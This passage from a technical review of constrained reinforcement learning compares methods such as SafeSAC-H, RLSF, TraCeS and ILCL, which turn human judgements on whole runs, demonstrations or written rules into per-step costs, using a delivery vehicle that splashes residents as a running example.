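The algorithm therefore rejects a compliant policy and keeps raising $\lambda$. The next table gives the largest share of unsafe runs that each form of the constraint allows at a target of 0.9, assuming every safe run scores exactly 1.

| Score of each unsafe run | Allowed by the average score | Allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 15.2% |
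| 0.1 | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| 0.01 | 10.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.0001 | 10.0% | 1.1% |

The bound becomes stricter as the network gets better at recognising unsafe runs. A perfect network would give every unsafe run a score of zero, and the bound would then allow no unsafe runs, whatever target the designer had chosen. With a target of 0.9, the agent may therefore produce fewer unsafe runs than the 10% it is allowed.

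Small errors on safe runs also add up. If the network gives every step of a safe run a 0.9999 probability of being safe, a run of 1,000 steps accumulates a cost of 0.1, which is almost the whole budget.

### Nine tasks and two ablations

Low and Kumar tested SafeSAC-H on nine simulated tasks, each with a rule that neither the safety model nor the agent was given.

| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| Walker2D, Hopper, HalfCheetah | A moving average of velocity must stay below a threshold (over the last 50 steps for Walker2D) |
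| Ball and car driving in a circle | Outside the safety zone for at most 15% of the last 20 steps |
| Ball and car running forward | As for the circle, with a limit on speed as well |
| Navigation | At most one step in the dangerous zone during the run |
| Air conditioning | Server room never too hot for two steps in a row |

For each task, they collected about 400,000 trajectories from an unconstrained agent while it was learning, labelled them with a Python script, and added labelled segments of them to the training data. The safety models reached 97% to 99% accuracy.

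The target was for 90% of trajectories to obey the rule throughout. Low and Kumar checked this using the true rule rather than the model's predictions, on 100 test runs for each of ten training seeds. They report that SafeSAC-H converged to safe policies with good returns in the seven robot tasks, while unconstrained SAC got higher returns but converged to unsafe behaviour.

The circle tasks allow violations in at most 15% of 20 steps, which means at most three in any 20 steps. A handwritten memory needs 1,140 values to track this rule. The network instead learned a usable summary from examples.

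The first ablation removed the memory from the inputs to the policy and its value estimates, but the safety model still used it to compute the probabilities. SafeSAC-H did better than this version on Walker2D, Hopper and the car's circle task. The reduced version performed decently on the other robot tasks, which Low and Kumar attribute to a link between the current state and the history. A robot that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a moment ago, so its current velocity is a good indicator of the moving average. The delivery vehicle's position doesn't provide similar information about its history.

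The second ablation kept the memory but adjusted $\lambda$ with the original constraint instead of the bound. This version missed the 90% target in every robot task. Low and Kumar conclude that it underestimates $\lambda$ and that the bound gives a better estimate. Another possible explanation is that the bound is stricter and so leaves room for errors elsewhere in the system. Running the original constraint with a higher target, such as 0.98, would help distinguish these explanations, but they do not report such a test.

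### Which judgements fit the model

SafeSAC-H assumes that a safe trajectory contains only safe segments. The residents' rule satisfies this assumption, since if a trajectory never has three successive splashes, neither does any segment of it.

The assumption that every segment of a safe run is also safe fails for rules about proportions. If the vehicle may drive fast through puddles for up to a quarter of its route, a safe run can contain a short segment in which it does so throughout, and a person shown only that segment would call it unsafe. The assumption also fails when the agent can repair damage, for example by cleaning a rug that it has dirtied. Because no $\log P_t$ is positive, the score of a run can never rise as the run goes on, so later good behaviour cannot restore it. The network could still fit such a rule if it recognised the last step and put the whole penalty there, but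 the labels for segments would then conflict with the labels for complete runs.

The finite state controller and the 2023 classifier don't assume that a trajectory remains in violation once it has violated the constraint, since both assign a category only after the whole run. The assumption is reasonable for harm that cannot be undone. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), a later method that learns a violation signal for each step, states it explicitly.

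### Who supplies the labels

In all three sets of experiments, the researchers knew the rule that defined the labels, so they could measure accuracy. They did not test the situation that motivates the methods, in which people can recognise unsafe behaviour but cannot define it. The experiments show that a model can recover a consistent rule from examples, but residents may disagree with one another or judge the same run differently on different days.

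A designer who can write a labelling script can often write the memory and the cost too. Learning may still be worthwhile when the exact memory would be too large, as with the 20-step rule. In that case, the labels make the computation easier, but the designer still needs to know the rule.

The number of labels matters much more when people supply them. At ten seconds per run, 400,000 trajectories would take about 1,100 hours to label, or 28 working weeks of 40 hours. Labelling the segments would take even longer. At the same speed, the 75 runs that trained the box-pushing controller would take less than 13 minutes. The tasks are too different to compare efficiency fairly, but the gap suggests how much labelling a designer can avoid by naming the relevant propositions. TraCeS also reduces the work, by selecting runs for labelling where its model is most uncertain.

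Learning the safety model also requires unsafe examples. In a simulator, an unconstrained agent produces them as it learns. On a real street, the vehicle has to splash the residents on three successive laps to produce each one. The designer could instead use records from before anyone complained, or show the residents simulated runs, although they may judge a simulated splash less harshly than a real one.

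## Turning trajectory labels into per-step costs

The residents judge whole runs, but most CMDP algorithms need a cost for each step. Credit assignment is the task of dividing a judgement on a whole run among its steps.

A trajectory's total cost can be divided among its steps in many ways. If the rejected run FFFSSSSSSS (F for fast, S for slow) must have a total cost of 1, the designer could put all of it on the third fast pass, a third on each of the first three passes, or all of it on the last lap. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) proves that this choice does not affect which policy is best. Each run has the same total however the cost is divided, so each policy has the same expected cost. The proof assumes undiscounted totals, since with a discount the timing of a cost would matter.

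How a run's cost is divided among its steps affects how easily an agent learns. If the cost always arrives on the last lap, the agent needs many runs to work out which earlier pass caused it. The designer also needs costs for new runs that nobody has labelled, so the division has to follow a pattern a model can learn.

### Copying the label to every step

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) present a method called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An evaluator watches a whole run and then labels successive segments of it, which can be as long as the run. The evaluator must label a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expect people to apply it more consistently than a count of unsafe steps or an overall impression.

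They assume that each state-action pair has a true cost of 0 or 1. If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a step is safe, a segment is safe with probability $\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$. Fitting this product directly fails on long segments. If a network initially gives every step a probability of 0.5, a 500-step segment gets a probability below $10^{-150}$, and the gradients soon vanish or explode.

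RLSF instead copies each segment's label to all of its steps and trains an ordinary classifier on them. With $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the number of times a step occurs in safe and unsafe segments, the best classifier gives

$$p^*(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a) + n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}.$$

The inferred cost is 1 if this value is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

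If the labels are correct, an unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so its inferred cost is always 1. A safe step also gets a cost of 1 if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Given enough feedback on every step, the inferred cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, so a policy that stays within the budget on the inferred cost also stays within it on the true cost.

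That guarantee can require giving up a lot of reward. If the residents reject 60 runs out of 100, even leaving the depot gets a cost of 1, because every run includes it.

The residents' rule doesn't fit the method's assumption, since no pass is unsafe on its own. Suppose the training runs come from a vehicle that chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to pass each puddle fast or slow. About 61% of its fast passes and 41% of its slow ones occur in runs that the residents reject, so RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to every fast pass and 0 to every slow one. These are the same costs as in the designer's first attempt, and no budget makes them express the rule. If the vehicle drives fast with probability 0.7, about 77% of its slow passes also occur in rejected runs, so RLSF assigns them a cost of 1 as well.

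Some overestimates may never be corrected, because the agent avoids steps with a high inferred cost and so doesn't collect new feedback on them. If a cost is too low, the agent keeps taking the step and soon gets new labels for it. Chirra and colleagues suggest that uncorrected overestimates are one reason their agents became too cautious when they kept only recent feedback.

### How RLSF chooses runs, and how well it works

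RLSF collects labels only when a run contains enough states that have not appeared in earlier feedback, counting similar states as the same. It therefore collects fewer labels as training goes on. In one comparison, about 1,950 labelled runs chosen this way gave better results than 2,000 chosen at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks, using a script in place of the human evaluator. They report that in seven tasks it achieved at least about 80% of the performance of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and the true cost. The comparison is demanding because it sets RLSF's average over six training runs against PPO's best run. They also reused a cost learned from a simple robot to train a four-legged one, without new labels. In the task of driving in a circle, the four-legged robot earned less reward with the reused cost than with the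 true cost (2.00 against 2.69), but committed fewer violations.

But in the four hardest benchmark tasks, and in a separate driving simulator, each segment was a single step, which leaves no credit to assign. The robots in the benchmark tasks touch small obstacles so briefly that a label for a long run gives little information about which step was at fault. In the simulator, an untrained agent drove so badly that the evaluator would have rejected every long segment. One of the benchmark tasks used 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps, or about 7.9 million single-step labels, which a script can supply but residents could not.

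### When nobody knows the budget

RLSF also needs the budget. Chirra and colleagues say designers typically know this predefined limit on acceptable cost or risk. Low and colleagues disagree, giving the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This may be acceptable at low speed but not on a clear road at high speed, so a fixed cost and a fixed limit on time outside the lane would both be wrong. Someone watching could still judge whether the drive was acceptable.

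A designer could try to learn both numbers from such labels, using a network for the cost $\hat c$ and a single number for the budget $\hat b$:

$$\hat P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Bigl(\hat b - \sum_t \hat c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding the same constant to the budget and to every run's total cost leaves this prediction unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the budget or the total costs. For the delivery vehicle, suppose one solution assigns a cost of 1 to a fast pass and 0 to a slow one, with a budget of 4. Another assigns 2 and 1, with a budget of 14. A run with $n$ fast passes out of 10 has $4-n$ of its budget left under the first solution and $14-(10+n)=4-n$ under the second.

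This ambiguity is harmless if the algorithm limits the same total it used to fit the labels. But Low and colleagues, who built this model as a baseline, fitted the labels with an undiscounted total and then limited a discounted one. With a discount of 0.9 per lap, the second solution adds only 6.5 to the vehicle's total cost but 10 to its budget, so it allows 3.5 more than the first. Low and colleagues suspect that the ambiguity contributed to the baseline's erratic results, and the discount is one way it could have.

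Li and colleagues fix the budget at 0, which removes the freedom to shift both numbers. Low and colleagues instead avoid learning a budget in the units of the hidden cost.

### Dividing successive probabilities

Their method is TraCeS. They published a new version in 2026 with the title *Learning Per-Timestep Constraint-Violation Credit from Sparse Trajectory-Level Labels*.

Let $q_t$ be the estimated probability that a run has not yet broken the rule by the end of step $t$, with a value of 1 before the run starts. The credit for step $t$ is the ratio of successive probabilities:

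$$\Delta_t = \frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}$$

Multiplying the credits cancels every $q_t$ except the last, so their product is the probability for the whole run. As in SafeSAC-H, the cost of a step is the negative logarithm, here $-\log \Delta_t$.

Suppose the probability starts at 1.0 and is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 after the next three steps.

| Step | Probability of no violation so far | Credit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
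| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The third step receives about 91% of the total cost of 1.20. The second step has a cost of zero, although the run is probably unsafe. RLSF would have given all three steps the same label.

Ratios can assign too high a cost to steps taken after a violation has probably happened. A fall in the probability of safety from 0.01 to 0.001 has a cost of 2.30, more than twice that of a fall from 0.9 to 0.3, even though the trajectory was already almost certainly unsafe. TraCeS caps the cost of each step at 7 for numerical stability, but this cap is too high to prevent the problem.

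The designer chooses the share $d$ of runs that must be acceptable, and can do so without knowing the scale of the hidden cost. The Jensen bound then turns $d$ into a budget for the learned costs, as in SafeSAC-H.

A recurrent network computes each credit by comparing its memory before and after the step. It outputs a range of possible costs, which gives a rough measure of uncertainty. TraCeS selects for labelling the runs whose total cost is most uncertain relative to its average. With 1,000 labelled runs, this selection method kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 test tasks, while random selection exceeded the limit on two.

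The main experiments also labelled each run every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks, according to whether it had broken the rule so far. An evaluator would therefore have to identify the 20-step stretch in which the run first became unacceptable. When Low and colleagues labelled 5,000 runs only once each, at the end, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it was about twice the limit.

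### Twelve tasks with a hidden cost

The 12 tasks limit either the speed of simulated robots or the time they spend outside a boundary. The hidden cost is 1 for each violating step, and the budget is 25 per run. A script used this cost and budget to produce the labels. This table shows the number of tasks in which each method's average cost was at most 25.

| Method | What it knows | Tasks within the limit |
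|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | Cost and budget | 7 of 12 |
| The same, with a feedback controller for the multiplier | Cost and budget | 11 of 12 |
| RLSF | Budget | 7 of 8 |
| Baseline that learns a cost and a budget | Neither | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 12 of 12 |

TraCeS earned between 79% and 119% of the return of PPO with a feedback controller. On some tasks, the gap is larger once cost is included. On HalfCheetah, PPO with the controller earned a return of 3,008 at an average cost of 3.6, while TraCeS earned 2,373 at a cost of 22.4.

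TraCeS had a higher return than RLSF on all four circle tasks and on Ant, a four-legged robot, but RLSF had both a higher return and a much lower cost on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. For Walker2D, RLSF used 15,227 labelled runs and TraCeS used 5,735. But the labels suited TraCeS better, because they marked a run as unsafe only when its total cost exceeded the budget, whereas RLSF assumes that a single unsafe step is enough.

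TraCeS aimed for 90% of runs to be acceptable, but the averages don't show whether it met that target. On one task, its average cost was 24.7, which is possible even if half of the runs went over the budget. Low and colleagues would need to report the share of acceptable runs to settle this.

In a small study, a human evaluator watched HalfCheetah and rejected any run in which it fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs for each of three training seeds, TraCeS avoided a fall in 66.7% of test runs, compared with 50.0% for RLSF and 33.3% for the baseline. The results varied widely between seeds, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. A fall is also easy to recognise and define, unlike the judgements that motivate TraCeS.

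Mistaken labels affected some robots more than others. When Low and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels, the average cost for Hopper, a one-legged robot, rose from 18.0 to 33.9, while three other robots stayed within the cost limit. When they reversed 20%, three of the four robots exceeded it.

### Harm that later actions repair

TraCeS shares SafeSAC-H's assumption that a broken rule stays broken, so no credit can exceed 1. Suppose a robot dirties a rug at step 2 and always cleans it at step 3, and a person accepts the run after step 1, rejects it after step 2 and accepts it again after step 3. The closest non-increasing fit to these labels gives a probability of 0.5 after both steps 2 and 3. Dirtying the rug then costs 0.69, more than six times the budget of 0.105 for $d=0.9$, and cleaning it doesn't lower the total. The robot would learn not to dirty the rug at all, even if its owner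 would be happy for it to clean up afterwards.

Low and colleagues reply that many violations are irreversible, and that the assumption matches a limit on accumulated cost when costs are nonnegative. This is true of their benchmarks. But the rule that allows fast driving through puddles in a quarter of the steps needs negative costs, so the assumption excludes some rules that even a handwritten per-step cost can express.

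A missing fact can cause the same problem even when the harm is irreversible. In the market example, where someone is standing by the puddle with probability 0.2, the best estimate of the probability that the run is still safe falls to 0.8 after a fast pass. If the microphone then picks up no shout, the estimate should return to 1. That requires a credit of 1.25, which TraCeS does not allow. TraCeS could instead lower the probability only after a shout, but it would then assign the cost to the step after the splash. Low and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the label depends only on the recorded run.

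### A cost that depends on the history

In tests on four of the tasks, the learned costs were highest around the step where the hidden total passed 25. The hidden cost was the same for every violating step, so TraCeS did not recover it, and Low and colleagues do not claim it does. Similarly, if the limit were four splashes per run, a well-trained network would assign almost no cost to the first four splashes and a high cost to the fifth.

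The fifth splash can happen in the same position and after the same action as the first, so the learned cost is a per-step cost only if the state includes the network's memory $h_t$. Like SafeSAC-H, TraCeS therefore gives $h_t$ to the policy and to the network that predicts future cost.

It does not give the memory $h_t$ to the network that predicts future reward, on the grounds that the reward for each step depends only on the state and action. But future reward still depends on the memory if the policy does. A vehicle that has just driven fast twice must slow down at the next puddle, so its expected future reward is lower than that of a vehicle in the same position that has just driven slowly. Low and colleagues report that giving this network the memory made no material difference in their implementation, but it might in a task like this one.

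Gelo and colleagues also compute costs that depend on the history, but they store each cost with only the current state and action. An agent trained on these records would learn roughly the average cost of a fast pass across all the histories in the data. It could not distinguish a harmless first pass from a third in a row, so it would face the same limits as with an ordinary per-step cost.

### Stop signals, direct training and safer exploration

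Gelo and colleagues use a fixed set of recorded runs, in which a monitor stops each unsafe run at its first violation. The stop shows when the violation happened, but not which earlier steps led to it. Their method trains a network to predict after each step whether the run will end in a stop, and sets each step's cost to the change in that prediction. Suppose the prediction is 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 after the first three steps, and the monitor stops the run at the fourth. The costs are then 0.1, 0.8, 0 and 0.1, so the second step, perhaps entering a bend too fast, receives most of the total. TraCeS would assign the cost mainly to the collision at the fourth step, because it estimates whether a violation has already happened.

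In simulated highway driving and a robot-arm task, this reduced violations roughly fivefold. Gelo and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of return in the highway task, but they had too few training seeds to rule one out. They tried several budgets and reported the policy with the fewest violations for each method, so a designer who cannot test policies this way may get worse results. They acknowledge that the costs reflect statistical association, so a harmless step that often comes before a violation can receive a cost too.

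Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, do without a cost model, because errors in learned costs can accumulate over long tasks. They score a segment by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under a reference policy:

$$\psi_\pi(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

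The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the score. Training raises the score for safe segments and lowers it for unsafe ones. The reported results are better than those of offline methods that had the true reward and cost. But the score is still a sum over steps, so lowering it for an unsafe segment also makes that segment's harmless actions less likely, unless safe segments contain enough of the same actions to compensate.

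Two other methods start from a collection of bad runs and a larger, unlabelled collection. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns a cost by comparing groups of runs, given only that some of the groups consist entirely of bad runs. It then uses the cost to pick out better behaviour in the unlabelled collection and trains the agent to imitate it. One of its theoretical results assumes that the bad runs have similar costs, which would not hold if some contained a single splash and others a crash. *OSIL* (2026) learns a cost that estimates how likely behaviour is to be bad, then limits that cost while maximising a lower bound on the reward. It needs many high-reward runs in the unlabelled collection.

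TraCeS and RLSF both allow violations while the agent is learning. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead requires every policy tried during training to satisfy the constraint, even though the agent learns about safety only from yes-or-no judgements. In its experiments, the method never violated the constraint. A standard method, which adjusts a multiplier, came closer to the best reward but repeatedly violated the constraint. The theoretical bound on the number of judgements grows at least as fast as $\epsilon^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies that part of the bound by 256.

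## Getting costs from step-by-step feedback, demonstrations, comparisons and written rules

When labels apply to whole runs, an algorithm has to work out which pass caused the complaint. The residents could also stop the vehicle when it does something wrong, drive the route themselves, say which of two runs was worse, or write their rule as a sentence.

| Source | What a person supplies | What the method infers | Can history enter? |
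|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step feedback | A judgement on one action in one state | A penalty for each state and action | Only if the state already contains the memory |
| Demonstrations | Runs by an expert, and usually the reward | What the expert avoided | Only in versions that learn rules about sequences |
| Written rules | A sentence | A cost model or a piece of code | If the model or code reads the whole run |
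| Comparisons | Which of two outputs is more harmful | A cost for a whole output | As far back as the text the cost model reads |

### Approving and correcting single actions

In the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, an agent collects judgements on single actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for each state and action, and then plans again. The planning problem reverses the roles of reward and cost in a CMDP:

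$$\min_\pi\; J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_r(\pi) \ge V^* - \delta$$

$V^*$ is the best return when side effects are ignored, and $\delta$ is the slack, the amount of return the user will give up. Both are defined as in Srivastava and colleagues' linear program, but this planner enforces the slack separately in each state. Each slow pass reduces the delivery vehicle's return by 1, so a slack of 6 leaves it with four fast passes, the same as a budget of 4. Slack is easier to choose for a user who knows the loss from a late delivery but not how many splashes are too many.

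An algorithm can also calculate the slack. It solves the task once with every action available and once without the actions that cause side effects. The difference in return is the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, but it may sacrifice too much return for the side effects it prevents. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case where half the slack would leave an expected penalty of only 3. If the task is impossible without side effects, the user has to choose the slack.

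They compared four kinds of human feedback:

| Feedback | What the person does | What the agent records | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | States the exact penalty for a randomly chosen action | That penalty | People rarely know the number |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects a randomly chosen action | Zero or a fixed penalty | Strict judges treat mild and severe harm alike, and lenient judges let mild harm pass |
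| Correction | Watches the agent, stops a bad action and names a better one | A fixed penalty for every action except the one named | Needs constant supervision and penalises other acceptable actions |
| Demonstration | Performs the whole task | A fixed penalty wherever the agent's own plan differs | Gives no information about places the person never visits |

In the box-pushing and driving tasks, corrections needed few samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries. Demonstrations did not always reduce side effects, even when the agent received more demonstrations. When side effects were unavoidable, strict approval did worse, because an agent that has learned the same penalty for every harm cannot choose the smaller one.

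The agent can also explore in a simulator that reports penalties. Saisubramanian and colleagues had it try random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, with similar results. All three versions probably stayed near the agent's original route, and knowing about side effects there was often enough. Corrections also come from that route, so they are efficient at first but may reveal little about a very different route the agent takes after replanning.

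None of these kinds of feedback conveys the residents' rule to a vehicle that sees only its position. Suppose the vehicle always drives fast, and a resident corrects it on every third successive fast pass. After ten passes, the vehicle has recorded seven as acceptable and three as unacceptable, all in the same state. If the fixed penalty is $k$, a model that predicts the average assigns $0.3k$ to every fast pass. The vehicle then slows down as often as its slack allows, but has no basis for choosing which laps. Asking a resident to approve or reject driving fast at the puddle doesn't work either, because the answer depends on how many fast passes came before.

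When the state includes the capped counter, the same three corrections are enough to determine the cost. All three apply to a fast pass with the counter at 2, and every other fast pass has a penalty of zero. Feedback on single steps can therefore determine the cost only after someone has added the necessary memory to the state by other means.

If the state description cannot be improved, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest changing the environment. A person watches sample runs, makes a small change and checks whether the agent can still do its task. This also works for harm that depends on a whole trajectory, because the person judges the resulting behaviour directly. In the running example, the residents could fill in the puddle.

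### Inferring a constraint from what an expert avoids

Someone who already does the task safely may find it easier to demonstrate it than to judge the agent's actions. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from such demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that most methods assume a known reward, because many combinations of reward and constraint could explain the same behaviour. If an expert passes up a higher reward, the method attributes this to a constraint.

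Suppose a driver can return to the depot through a market square for a return of 10, by the ring road for 9 or along a farm track for 5. In five demonstrations, the driver always takes the ring road. A common model of an imperfect expert assigns a trajectory $\tau$ with return $r(\tau)$ the probability

$$P_C(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}\;\mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ obeys } C]}{\sum_{\tau' \text{ obeys } C} e^{r(\tau')}}.$$

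Better routes are more likely, and routes that break the constraint $C$ are impossible. The next table compares three possible constraints.

| Forbidden routes | Probability of one ring-road trip | Probability of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 0.14% |
| Square | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Square and farm track | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the square makes the demonstrations over 600 times more likely. Forbidding the farm track as well raises their likelihood by less than another 10%, because the driver had little reason to use it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced this way of ranking constraints by likelihood. Without a limit on the size of the constraint, the method would forbid everything the expert did not do, so Liu and colleagues describe a penalty for each added state or action. With a suitable penalty, the method forbids the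 square but not the track.

These demonstrations don't show that the track is safe, because they would look the same if it ran through a school playground. Demonstrations of other tasks can help. If the driver also has to deliver to the farm and still avoids the track, that is evidence that the track is unsafe.

The inference also depends on the expert being close to optimal. A driver who doesn't know about the short cut through the square, or who dislikes cobbles, would make the same five trips as one who is forbidden to use it. The model allows for some poor choices among permitted routes, but if the driver goes through the square even once by mistake, the constraint against it has a likelihood of zero, regardless of the other trips.

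In larger problems, the method cannot list every route, so it alternates between training an agent under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to penalise what the agent does but the expert does not. It stops when the agent behaves like the expert. With neural networks, the constraint can be a classifier $\phi(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a step is allowed, with $-\log\phi(s,a)$ as its cost. Both the agent and the expert take many harmless steps, such as leaving the depot. Liu and colleagues warn that this overlap gives the classifier conflicting updates and can make it reject safe states.

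A designer could instead learn a penalty and add it to the reward, but the penalty may not carry over to a new task. Liu and colleagues show this with an example much like the one above. A penalty of 1.5 for the square explains the driver's choice, since $10 - 1.5 = 8.5$ is less than the ring road's return of 9. If roadworks then reduce the ring road's return to 8, an agent with that penalty goes through the square, whereas an agent with a constraint still avoids it. The constraint is better if the square is forbidden, but not if the driver merely prefers to avoid it.

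### Learning without unsafe runs

Training an agent under a partly learned constraint can cause the harm the constraint is meant to prevent. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by using only safe demonstrations and a dynamics model learned from those demonstrations.

Their method uses two kinds of evidence. One comes from the mathematical conditions for a constrained optimum. Suppose a driver holds a steady 30 km/h on a street where going faster would earn more reward. If $v$ is the speed, $r(v)$ the reward and $c(v) \le 0$ the unknown constraint, a locally best speed satisfies

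$$r'(v) = \lambda\,c'(v), \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,c(v) = 0.$$

Since $r'(30)$ is positive, $\lambda$ must be positive, so $c(30)=0$ and the limit is exactly 30 km/h. The other evidence comes from nearby runs that the dynamics model generates. If the model predicts that driving at 33 km/h would have earned more reward, the method treats that run as a violation, because a good driver would otherwise have chosen it.

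Zhang and colleagues report that the method learned safer behaviour from less data than earlier offline methods in simulated robot tasks. The method relies on the dynamics model, so if the car could not actually reach 33 km/h, it would infer a speed limit when the real cause was a weak engine. They also analyse how such model errors affect the recovered constraint.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a method that estimates how safe states are and learns a policy meant to return the agent to safe states when it strays from the demonstrations. This may be enough to control one agent, but the method doesn't recover a constraint, so it gives the designer no cost function to inspect or reuse.

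*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) learns rules that a designer can read and inspect. The method draws boxes around the measurements that occur in the demonstrations and assigns a cost of 1 to everything outside them. It then trains an agent and drops the rules that the agent rarely breaks, since those rules probably forbid things nobody would want to do. In a small navigation example, this reduces six rules to one, which forbids going above 0.3 on the vertical axis while between 0.1 and 0.7 on the horizontal axis.

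A union of boxes can leave out points that lie between two of its points, so it is not always convex. Baert and colleagues support the method with the claim that it is, but the safe region in their example is L-shaped, and the midpoint between its two arms is forbidden. An agent could therefore have safe measurements on average and still enter the forbidden area. Their argument about averages fails, but their cost doesn't depend on the claim because it checks each step.

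They also tested whether a constraint learned on one task works for another. One task was to reach a goal and the other was to push a box to a goal, both while avoiding hazards.

| Constraint learned from | Agent trained on | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal task | Goal task | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing task | Goal task | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing task | Pushing task | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Goal task | Pushing task | 0.6 | 54.5 |

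The hazards were equally dangerous in both tasks, so a correct constraint should have worked in both. But the constraint from the pushing task was too strict for the goal task, and the one from the goal task was too lenient for the pushing task. The demonstrators in the pushing task were agents that performed poorly even with the true cost, and Baert and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrations limits what their method can learn.

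### Demonstrations of a rule that depends on history

Suppose an expert drives the route as FFSFFSFFSF and never breaks the residents' rule. A method that forbids single state-action pairs learns nothing from this, because the expert sometimes drives fast at the puddle. It therefore allows the vehicle to drive fast on every lap.

A method that limits a total cost does only slightly better. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses an approach in which the learner must not exceed the expert's total under any candidate cost $c$:

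$$\max_{c}\; J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_E) \le 0$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The expert makes seven fast passes per run, so the learner is allowed to average up to seven. The memoryless counterpart of the expert's policy meets that limit but breaks the rule in most runs, and more demonstrations would not change this.

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) observes that work on learning constraints had mostly assumed constraints that do not change over time. It learns temporal-logic formulas from successful examples alone. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) addresses tasks whose goals depend on history. It notes that directly extending the usual inference takes time exponential in the length of a run, so it uses a compact decision diagram whose size grows at most linearly.

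*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) alternates between formula learning and constrained reinforcement learning. The formula-learning step searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the agent's runs as possible violate. The reinforcement learning step turns the formula into an automaton, adds the automaton's state to the recorded state, and trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can without breaking the formula.

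For the delivery vehicle, the learner would begin by driving fast on every lap. The simplest formula that rejects this and accepts the expert is "drive slowly at least once". The learner could satisfy it by driving fast nine times and slowly once, so the search would need a stricter formula. As the learner keeps pursuing reward, it exposes loose formulas, and the search may eventually reach "never three fast passes in a row". This is not guaranteed, and Cho and colleagues allow only four or five rounds.

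The search is a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates formulas and favours short ones. It uses measurements that the designer provides, such as the distance to a coloured region. In one task, a simulated agent had to avoid red regions throughout and blue regions until it reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method recovered nearly the same formula and distances.

Cho and colleagues then trained agents with the learned constraints in new environments. The other methods, which learned per-step constraints or imitated the expert, violated the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one imitation method in one task. The new method had the lowest violation rate in every task, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs in a task where a gripper inserts a peg into a tilted hole. Most of these violations were slight, and Cho and colleagues attribute them partly to the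 Lagrange multiplier, which let the agent trade some violations for reward.

To separate errors in the formula from errors in the agent's training, they looked only at runs that satisfied one example learned formula for each task. On average, 7.8% of those runs broke the true rule. So the learned formulas were much better than the agents' behaviour suggests, and a method that strictly enforces them might be safer.

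### Rules written as sentences

The residents can state their rule in one sentence, so the designer may not need demonstrations. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu et al., NeurIPS 2024) translates sentences such as "don't drive after you drink" into costs. Its constraints apply to whole runs and fall into four groups: limits on how often something may happen, forbidden sequences, distances to keep, and sums, such as losing 3 health points for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass.

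One neural network turns the run so far into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for the sentence stating the rule. Training brings the two lists close together when the run breaks the rule and pushes them apart when it doesn't. It also separates the step where the violation happens from earlier steps in the same run. If the two lists are close enough, the system predicts a violation and assigns a cost of 1. Otherwise, another network assigns a smaller cost to steps that bring a violation nearer. The policy takes the sentence and a summary of the history as input, so it can act on a rule that depends on earlier steps.

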